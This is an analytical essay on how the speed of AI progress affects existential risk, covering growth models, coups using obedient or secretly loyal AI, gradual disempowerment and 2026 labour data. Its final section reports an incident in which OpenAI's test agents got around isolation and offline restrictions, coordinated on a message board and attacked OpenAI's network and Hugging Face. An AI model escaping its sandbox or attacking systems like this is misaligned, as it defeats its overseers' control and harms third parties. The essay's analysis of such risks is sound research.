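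His comparison with aircraft is less convincing for the most dangerous systems. Engineers can learn from a plane crash because the rest of the world survives it. People may find many faults by using weaker models widely, but they cannot safely learn this way whether a much stronger system would seize power. Good behaviour in current models is also limited evidence of how systems that people can no longer check would behave.

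Much of the dispute is about facts as well as values. In the first worked example, a year of research lowers the risk from 50% to 39%. Waiting that year would be worthwhile by Barnett's standard. He favours acceleration because he thinks the true risk is far lower and a year's delay would hardly change it.

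## Economic growth models in which faster progress lowers total risk

Bostrom's calculations concern the launch of a single system. Economists have also asked how the speed of technological progress in general affects the chance that civilisation survives. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) conclude that faster progress usually lowers the total risk, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous. They reach this result mainly by assuming that governments buy more safety as their countries get richer.

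### The time of perils

Humanity can already destroy itself, for instance with nuclear weapons, but can't yet reliably prevent this. Writers such as the astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit thought this period might be a temporary "time of perils", and that a civilisation that got through it could last a very long time. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that people usually assert that the danger will pass without explaining why.

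Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain this by arguing that safety is a luxury. We may be advanced enough to build dangerous technology but not yet rich enough to give up much for protection against it. In *Securing Posterity*, published in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner points out that people today sacrifice far more to prevent deaths than people did a century ago. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also finds the idea consistent with data on health spending. But people buy health care mostly for themselves and their families, while spending to prevent extinction also benefits everyone who doesn't pay for it.

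### Why speed can reduce risk

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose this rate, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. The chance of surviving indefinitely is then

S = e^(−X), where X = ∫ (δ(A) / Ȧ) dA.

Here Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances and X is the cumulative risk. A society that moves through a dangerous stage twice as fast accumulates half as much risk. If the stage has a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year, spending 50 years in it gives a 9.5% chance overall, and spending 25 years gives 4.9%.

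Speed helps only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero fast enough for X to be finite. Otherwise a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping permanently also makes a catastrophe certain, because the hazard rate then stays above zero. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, uses this to argue against pauses in general. But at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, stagnation would have to last about 690 years before a catastrophe became as likely as not. A two-year pause would add a risk of only about 0.2%.

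### How wealth buys safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add policy. A society can consume everything its technology allows, or give some of it up by banning risky products or paying for services such as pandemic detection. If x is the share of possible consumption that it keeps, it consumes A·x, and the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β.

The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. The exponent α measures how strongly better technology raises the danger, and β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than both α and 1. A society can then lower the hazard rate by holding its consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety.

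Whether it wants to do this depends on diminishing marginal utility, the idea that an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. In economic models, the value of an extra dollar is often proportional to c^(−γ), where c is consumption and γ sets how quickly the value falls as consumption rises. With γ at 1.5, someone ten times richer values an extra dollar about 1/32 as much. Richer people also have more to lose because their lives are better.

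A poor society therefore spends nothing on safety in this model, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once the society is rich enough, it gives up more and more consumption for safety, and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the theory that pollution rises and then falls as countries develop. Long-term survival is possible only if γ is above 1, because otherwise the hazard rate falls too slowly.

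In their numerical example, γ is 1.5, α is 1, β is 2, and technology grows by 2% a year from 1949. The hazard rate is now about 0.1% a year and peaks at just under 0.2% in about 25 years. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%. Safety eventually takes so much of the economy's growth that consumption rises by only 0.8% a year.

Jumping ten years ahead along this path would raise the chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points. Cutting the hazard rate by a tenth at every date would raise it by almost three points. So even in a model where faster progress lowers total risk, modest improvements in safety can help much more than a decade of progress.

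In the model, even a government that discounts the future heavily spends more on safety as people get richer. Faster expected growth also makes the future more valuable, which gives the government a reason to spend more on safety today.

### Risk from each advance

The argument so far covers state risk, which builds up with time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also model step risk, which they call transition risk, by multiplying the hazard rate by Ȧ^ζ. The exponent ζ determines how the hazard rate depends on the speed of development.

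If ζ is 1, developing technology twice as fast doubles the risk per year but halves the number of years it takes, so total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, perhaps because people make more mistakes when they run several experiments at once, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk and so doubles the total. This kind of risk comes from running experiments, so the only sure way to avoid it is to stop completely.

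A good policy response can also make speed safer when the danger is step risk. Once a society has begun to spend on safety, a brief acceleration lowers total step risk whenever ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). If β and γ are both 2, ζ must be below 3. But this assumes that one safety measure can protect against several experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases can do this, but protective equipment can't, because each laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore call the effect of speed on step risk ambiguous.

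Supporters of faster AI development often overlook this qualification. *AI acceleration*, from Faster, Please!, argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to risk. This is true of the danger between steps. But going faster doesn't reduce danger that comes from the steps themselves, and it would be harmful if researchers needed the 20 years to make the steps safe.

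In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage that 2PM quotes, the safest rate can be finite when faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous, but it remains positive as long as there is any state risk. A positive rate could still be much slower than the current pace of AI development.

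### What happens when policy fails

But faster technological growth can make catastrophe certain if safety improves at a pace that doesn't depend on wealth. Treaties may take years to negotiate, for example, and a slow regulator may not speed up when the economy does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rate is δ = A·x, where A is technology and x falls over time t as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the chance of survival is about 14%. If the exponent rises to 0.75, the chance is about 2%, and at 1 or above it is zero.

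In a simpler calculation, the hazard rate starts at 0.1% a year and grows in line with technology until governments adopt a policy that removes it. Society is rich enough to want this policy once technology reaches 1.65 times its present level, which takes 25 years at 2% growth.

| When governments adopt the policy | 2% growth | 4% growth | 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as society is rich enough | 3.2% risk | 1.6% risk | 0.6% risk |
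| 15 years after that | 5.9% risk | 4.9% risk | 6.2% risk |
| In 25 years, whatever the growth rate | 3.2% risk | 4.2% risk | 10.6% risk |
| Never | Even odds of catastrophe after 135 years | Even odds after 84 years | Even odds after 43 years |

When governments respond immediately, faster growth is much safer. With a 15-year delay, 4% growth is slightly safer than 2%, but 10% is the most dangerous of the three. If an industry that profits from the risk captures its regulators and permanently blocks the policy, catastrophe is certain at any growth rate, but rapid growth brings it within the lifetimes of many people alive today.

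Rivalry can also prevent the response. In an online discussion of an early version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that fear of conquest can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich countries are. The Cold War supports his objection, since the superpowers grew richer for decades while their nuclear arsenals expanded. Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, is slightly more optimistic. In his model, if the race itself raises consumption, rivals eventually become rich enough to stop racing. They often take more risk than they would if they coordinated, but trust between them and a large lead for one side each improve the outcome.

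Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their result may not hold if policy is bad, but they reply that slowing technology reduces total risk only if the policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of growth. Critics do need to show this, but current policy does look severely inadequate. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this leaves out many relevant efforts. They also cite an estimate by Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending would cut the risk over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that would cost at most $50,000 per expected life saved. US agencies routinely value a life at about $10 million, so governments are neglecting safety spending that their own standards would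 justify.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones studies AI directly in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. He imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Society can run it for as long as it likes, then switch it off and keep the higher standard of living.

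Society should keep running the AI as long as

δ · v(c) ≤ g,

where δ is the yearly extinction risk, g is the growth rate, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the average American, since people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000. If the risk is 1% a year, society should stop when v reaches 10. The time this takes depends on γ.

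| γ | Best running time | Final consumption, compared with today | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

When γ is 1, more consumption always adds a useful amount of happiness, so a one-in-three chance of extinction can seem worth taking. When γ is 2 or 3, people soon have most of what money can give them and would rather stay alive to enjoy it. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, society shouldn't run the AI at all at any of these values of γ.

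Diminishing marginal utility leads Jones to recommend stopping early, but it leads Trammell and Aschenbrenner to favour faster growth. This is because Jones assumes that switching off the AI removes the danger, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that existing technology remains dangerous until society is rich enough to control it. Speed doesn't affect total risk in Jones's model, because if the AI doubled both growth and yearly risk, society would stop at the same level of consumption in half the time.

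### When AI also extends life

Jones also considers an AI that carries a one-time extinction risk when people first use it, and asks how large a risk they should accept. In the model, AI raises annual consumption growth from 2% to 10% and may cut the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | Largest acceptable risk, growth only | Largest acceptable risk, growth and half the death rate |
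|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In this model, extra consumption is worth less as people get richer, but extra years of life keep their value. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year on top of a 1% death rate, so halving the death rate reduces the total discount from 2% to 1.5%. That alone makes the future a third more valuable and justifies a risk of up to 25%. If the death rate stays the same and γ is 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only up to 7.1%.

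These high limits assume, as Bostrom's person-affecting calculations do, that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree and would accept less risk. But giving more weight to the future doesn't necessarily make his model more cautious, because future generations would live longer too. With a very low discount rate and a halved death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%.

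Jones's limits, like Bostrom's 97%, are not advice to go ahead at once, because he compares using the AI now only with never using it. He says that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk, and to apply his limits once waiting no longer helps. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an online extension of his model, includes pauses. In the version corrected in August 2025, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

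### How much to spend on safety

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, rich societies spend heavily on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to estimate how much spending would be reasonable for AI. He begins with COVID-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up about 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head of about $85,000.

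His main example has a 1% extinction risk at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and an amount equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best share of GDP to spend averages 8.1%. It is at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in one-third, mostly those where the risk is small or hard to reduce. These calculations do not count future generations.

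The figure of 15.8% looks much too high. Spending that share of GDP for ten years would cost about 1.6 years' GDP, but by Jones's valuation, removing the entire 1% risk is worth only about 1.2 years' GDP, and the spending removes only a third of that risk. The calculation seems to compare the benefits of ten years of spending with the cost of one year. Correcting this would make the best amount to spend zero in his main example, because the first $85,000 per person would remove only a quarter of the risk, a reduction worth $25,000.

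Large spending on safety could still be right if safety work is more productive than Jones assumes. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person, which is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. On his assumptions, the reduction would be about 0.03 points. The first billions of dollars might reduce risk by much more per dollar, because researchers can start with the most promising work, but nobody has measured how much they would achieve. Measuring how much a given amount of safety research reduces risk is therefore more useful than refining estimates of the value of a life.

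Jones adds that AI companies will take too many risks unless governments intervene, because they impose huge risks on other people. He suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, but leaves open which policies would work best.

### One planner, known risks and steady growth

All these models have a single planner who chooses for everyone. A commentary on Jones, *modifying jones ai dilemma model*, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if". Richer and poorer people would also choose differently. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, someone who consumes half the American average would want to run Jones's AI for about 11 years, while someone who consumes twice the average would never start it. Jones recognises that poorer people may be more willing to gamble. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) also asks whether entrepreneurs are unusually tolerant of risk, which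 would matter because they currently make many of the decisions.

Jones's planner also knows the risk in advance. Jones calls his figures of 1% and 2% a year "completely made up" and uses them to show how sensitive the answer is to the risk. That is a reasonable use of a model, but nobody can use the results to determine a safe running time. With γ at 1, doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the recommended running time from 40 years to zero, and no expert can tell those two risks apart. Later work such as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers pacing when safety productivity is uncertain.

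The most serious problem with using Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result to justify a race to superintelligence is that doing so treats AI as ordinary growth. Their example unfolds over centuries, and a reader of the early version asked why, when people usually discuss AI risk over a few decades. Five years of 2% growth would make people only about 10% richer and reduce the value of an extra dollar by about 14% when γ is 1.5. If superintelligence arrived that soon, people would have almost no time to become richer and spend more on safety. AI could make people rich much faster, but the system producing the growth might already be the main danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that society may never respond if an AI's values become fixed before anyone notices the risk.

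According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objected that the 2020 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model tied risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks probably come from technology. In the current version, they made risk depend directly on technology, which they believe meets his criticism. They also say their result covers only a balanced acceleration, in which protective technologies arrive sooner along with dangerous ones. The result therefore doesn't apply if companies speed up AI while alignment research and international agreements continue at their old pace.

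Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not oppose regulation either. Faster growth lowers risk in their model largely because it leads governments to impose severe restrictions on dangerous technology sooner. Faster, Please! concludes that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all", but if AI were the main source of danger, the same model would support strict limits on it and faster progress in most other fields.

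## A century of change in a decade, even with aligned AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result depends on governments having time to respond to new dangers as people get richer, and AI could take away most of that time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They reject the common view that everything depends on alignment because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and an aligned one would solve all our other problems. They claim that people would struggle to make good decisions during such rapid progress, but not that the progress itself would be worse than the usual kind.

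### From 1925 to 2025 in ten years

The thought experiment begins in 1925 and fits the next hundred years of discoveries into ten. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. On that schedule, the scientists who finished the Franck Report eight weeks before Hiroshima would have had less than six days to change anyone's mind. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a different and far riskier course.

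The danger comes from technology speeding up while people do not. If people also thought and acted ten times faster, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Official timetables also stay the same length. In 2020 a key FDA meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

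### How much research a century takes

The estimate of a century in a decade comes from a standard model of how research produces technology:

Ȧ/A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ/A is its growth rate, S is the total research effort, and α is a constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. They set β at 2.4 because new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Research effort has grown by about 4% a year, which gives steady technological growth of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

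For technology to advance ten times faster, research effort would have to increase about 21.5-fold at the start (10 to the power 1/0.75) and then grow by 40% a year. After ten years it would be roughly 620 times its original level (21.5 × 1.4¹⁰).

The number of human researchers could never grow that fast, but AI research effort might. In early 2025, the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would increase AI research effort 25-fold each year. In the more cautious of two scenarios, growth slows to fivefold a year once AI matches the combined effort of human researchers. Effort would still grow ten-million-fold in a decade, enough for more than 300 years of progress at the old rate.

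The calculation so far treats thinking as the only thing research needs, but researchers also need laboratories, and some experiments, such as drug trials, take a long time however clever the researchers are. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten million. But they credit Trammell with a more serious objection. If researchers have to wait for experiments that must happen one after another, adding more researchers may eventually achieve almost nothing. In a version of the model built on this assumption, a ten million-fold increase raises technological growth to 19.6% a year, only a little above the 15% that would count as a tenfold speed-up. That version also ignores the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case "no longer seems clear" when this is included.

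A century of progress in a decade is therefore plausible but uncertain. Progress would probably be fastest in mathematics, computer science and other fields that can rely on reasoning and simulation. Even thirty years of progress in ten would leave governments a third of the usual time to react.

### What can wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse list ten "grand challenges" that such a decade would bring: AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, concentration of power, the permanent entrenchment of one group's values, the treatment of AI agents and digital minds, the division of resources in space, new competitive pressures, damage to public reasoning, the sharing of abundance, and challenges nobody has foreseen yet.

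It makes sense to leave some problems to later AI. Searching for drugs by hand today will matter little if AI soon does it much faster. But a problem needs attention now if it will arrive before AI can solve it, or if the best chance to solve it will have passed by then.

| Problem | When to prepare | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new drugs | Later | AI would soon overtake today's work |
| Nanotechnology | Mostly later | It will probably arrive late, when better AI can help |
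| A group using AI to seize power | Now | It could happen before superintelligence, and the group would then control the superintelligence |
| Sharing power between rival countries | Now | The eventual winner will have no reason to share |
| New treaties and institutions | Now | They take years to negotiate, even with AI's help |
| Settling other star systems | Agree now to hold off | Delay would let people decide with better advice |

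The case for early agreement is strongest while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them had superintelligence, it would no longer have this reason to compromise. But governments may take a bargain seriously only once one side is ahead, as in the atomic talks of 1946, so there may be only a short time when a deal is both fair and politically possible.

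MacAskill and Moorhouse also want to slow the fastest part of the transition. A country with a large lead could use it to go more carefully, and governments could require safety tests before release. They also suggest starting earlier. If developers found more of the possible improvements in algorithms now, fewer would be left for AI to find in a sudden burst. This would work only if the early progress spread the change over more years. It could instead bring the whole transition forward before anyone was ready.

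### Seizing power with obedient AI

AI systems that followed every order could let a ruler do without soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse or change sides. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI loyal to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that the rest of the government then adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computer networks.

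*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives an example in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their firm's next model, and nobody checks what they do with it. It also describes how a company could gain power over a government without intending to, if the government came to depend on the company's AI for its most important operations.

If alignment means only obedience, improving it makes this danger worse. Developers can train AI to refuse to help with a coup, but they would have to decide in advance what counts as one. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI should do if it is told to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that might be unconstitutional. Refusals also offer little protection against the people who control the training, because those people can train the AI not to refuse.

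Such a regime could last much longer than earlier dictatorships. In *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"*, an interview recorded in February 2025, MacAskill points out that past rulers died and their successors drifted from their ideas. A regime that ran on AI could keep exact copies of its systems and restore them whenever they began to change.

Nobody has yet attempted a coup of this kind, so its likelihood is a matter of judgement. The danger is smaller while armies and police forces are made up mostly of people. The automation of the armed forces is therefore a better warning sign than any AI benchmark score, and governments have a reason to decide who can command military AI before they buy much of it.

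### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has encouraged them to provide schools and extend political rights. If AI did nearly all the work, these incentives would weaken, even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

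People could lose influence through a series of reasonable decisions. A firm that insisted on human approval for each purchase would lose business to one that didn't. A ministry would use AI to draft laws because it was faster, and then need AI to explain them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people get richer but have less and less say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

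Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would solve the economic problem, but by making people dependent on the state just as the state stopped needing them. They compare this to "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and can ignore their citizens.

The comparison is useful but doesn't show the outcome is inevitable. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found its first large oilfield in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests a country with strong institutions can keep them after the money arrives, which is an argument for building them first. But even oil states need human soldiers and officials, so none of them is a test of what would happen if a government needed almost nobody.

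*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted AI progress. That assumption is open to doubt, because people who lose their income usually notice, and they could vote or strike against further automation while they still had some leverage. It is more believable for the milder outcome, in which people are getting richer and have less reason to object. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track signs such as AI's share of national income and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, but they admit that nobody has a convincing plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

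### Weapons before defences

Aligned AI could also help one person design a weapon before anyone had built a defence against it. The design can spread as a file within hours, but a defence often has to be manufactured and installed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest protecting people from an engineered virus with germ-killing ultraviolet lamps in buildings, stocks of protective equipment and networks that detect new diseases. Even with AI to plan the work, someone would still have to make and install millions of lamps.

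Some new weapons could be cheap and easy to hide. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that ten billion drones the size of a large beetle, more than one for every person alive, would fit in a single large aircraft hangar. Defensive technology can be dangerous too. A country with reliable missile defence could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, and it might feel pressure to do so before its rivals caught up.

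The usual protection against a coup conflicts with the usual protection against these weapons. Giving many people access to powerful AI makes it harder for a small group to dominate the rest, but it also means more people could misuse it. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour wide access with narrow exceptions, such as help with designing biological weapons. This is sensible as long as developers can enforce the exceptions, but they can't once anyone can download and retrain a model.

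### Wages and votes in industrial Britain

Britain's industrial revolution gives some idea of what happens when machines work as their owners intend but institutions lag behind. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%. Allen argues that profits grew first because new machines made capital more valuable, and that owners reinvested those profits until, by about the middle of the nineteenth century, there was enough capital for wages to rise along with output.

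In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) disputes much of this account. He corrects the rise in output per worker to 39% and cites two other estimates of wage growth over the same period, 35% and 46.5%, though he doesn't prefer them. He also finds that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, while profits grew at the expense of landowners. He concludes that anyone looking for a case in which rapid automation sharply cut labour's share "must look elsewhere". Workers' living standards still lagged behind output, partly because the goods Britain made, such as cotton cloth, became cheaper relative to the goods workers bought.

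Population growth also held wages down. *When Did Growth Begin?* attributes the whole pause to it. Crafts estimates that in earlier times, population growth as fast as Britain's between 1770 and 1820 would have cut real wages by about 25%. Wages instead rose slightly, so stopping the machines would probably have left most workers poorer.

Averages like these leave out the people who did worst. In the 1780s factories began to produce cheap yarn, which created great demand for handloom weavers to turn it into cloth. In *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, Allen (2018) calls the 1790s their "golden age" but argues that their high earnings also made it profitable to develop machines to replace them. As power looms spread, cloth became cheaper and many weavers ended up poor or unemployed. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model of AI in which wages also rise at first, then collapse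 before automation is complete. If they are right, rising pay for people who work with AI is weak evidence that their jobs are secure.

Workers gained legal protection and the vote slowly. Richard Arkwright patented his spinning frame in 1769, but Parliament did not create a factory inspectorate until 1833 or limit women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day until 1847. The Reform Act of 1832 left most working men without a vote. Parliament extended the vote to many urban workmen in 1867, many rural ones in 1884, nearly all men and some women in 1918, and women on equal terms in 1928. If the technology had arrived ten times faster, Parliament would have had to appoint inspectors within six and a half years of Arkwright's patent to keep up as well as it did.

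In Allen's account, wages began to catch up around 1840, well before most workers could vote, because growing industries needed labour. If AI could replace nearly all workers, this would no longer happen, and people would depend on politics for their share of the gains. A century's delay in political reform would therefore be much more dangerous than it was then.

The British case is weak evidence about the effects of speed, because even on Allen's figures, output per worker grew by only about 0.6% a year during the pause. The case shows that gains can take two generations to reach most workers when change is slow, but not how much worse the delay would be if change were fast.

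### Separating the technology from the social decisions

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, doesn't want people to have to settle all these political questions as fast as the technology advances. He told Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, that the social transition should be "decoupled" from the technological one. Without coordination, he expects developers to build very capable AI within years, while people would normally take generations to decide how to reorganise world government or whether to hand the future over to machines. He thinks that, for now, developers should build only AI that lets people put off such decisions, and not systems that would be safe only once humanity was ready to hand over control.

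In the meantime, Christiano imagines AI running companies and even fighting wars on behalf of people, who would still own the companies and set the aims. Governments would restrict activities in which destruction is easier than defence. They might stop rich individuals from building their own tank factories, for instance, or ban AI from advising on mass murder. He expects the most dangerous technologies to require international agreements, and he doesn't think the arrangement would last forever.

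The proposal requires much less agreement than a full political settlement, and it could preserve the benefits of medical and scientific progress while people argued about the rest. But it assumes that people can delegate most work to AI without giving up control, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. A shareholder who can't understand any of a company's decisions has only limited control over it. To keep the larger choices open, governments would probably have to reserve some decisions for people, including the use of force and changes to the constitution, and accept some loss of efficiency.

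### Will organisations slow AI down?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the effects of AI will arrive gradually, because a new method changes little until people turn it into products and organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they expect human and organisational change to determine how soon its effects arrive. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

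MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to slow the spread of AI, while MacAskill and Moorhouse expect institutions to respond too late. Both pairs can be right about different parts of society. Hospitals and schools will probably adopt AI slowly, which delays the benefits as well as the disruption. But a laboratory that automates its own research, or a group that wants a biological weapon, doesn't need anyone else to reorganise. Slow diffusion therefore gives good reason to expect gradual change in most workplaces, but it offers much less protection against coups and new weapons.

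The two sides also agree on some of the remedies. Kapoor and his co-authors urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Most of MacAskill and Moorhouse's recommendations would fit into one of those two categories.

### Could aligned AI speed up institutions?

If AI can accelerate science, it might also help governments keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could forecast the effects of policies, check claims in public debate and find bargains that human negotiators miss. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. AI could also inspect a rival's facilities, report only whether it was keeping an agreement, and delete all other information. This could remove an obstacle to arms control. In 1946, for example,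 inspectors would have shown American bombers where to strike.

Some of these gains are available already, but governments make poor use of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive posts could not easily use the best models that anyone else could buy. Governments could fix this fairly cheaply. Getting leaders to take good advice is harder, since many choose advisers for their loyalty and could choose AI the same way. The same technology could also produce more persuasive propaganda than anything today.

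AI could speed up the analysis, drafting and checking involved in politics. It can't speed up consent as much, because people need time to understand a proposal, argue about it and decide whether they trust those who made it. Members of a parliament that approved a thousand pages of AI-written law each day would no longer be governing in any useful sense. Faster institutions would therefore allow somewhat faster AI development, but probably not ten times faster.

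### Jobs in 2026

Early evidence from the labour market about how quickly AI is changing society is mixed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) reported on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The study attributes the gap to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs, and names AI only as a possible cause.

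Young workers may be feeling the change first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in the total number of employees. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) reported that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, and that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

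These findings fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than they fit a sudden replacement of workers. Employers seem to be adjusting mainly by hiring fewer beginners, and part of that decline may have other causes, such as the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023. But the handloom weavers had good years before the power loom replaced them, so a few years of modest effects can't rule out a rapid change later. Employment figures can't measure the risk of a coup or an engineered epidemic either, since both could happen while most people still had jobs.

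## What fast AI progress disrupted in 2026

Employment changes slowly, but several events in 2026 tested how institutions cope with sudden change. AI agents broke into another company's computers. AI tools found serious flaws in software that runs most websites, and AI models found weaknesses in new cryptography. OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in one day. The damage was mostly lost time and money. In most cases, better-prepared institutions would have helped more than slower AI development. Cryptography is a partial exception, because replacing it takes years.

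### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several AI models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They then attacked parts of OpenAI's own network and Hugging Face, which runs an online library of AI models and datasets. The model most responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never planned to release.

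*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony from Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Painter said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. By his account, roughly 1,200 of them joined an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

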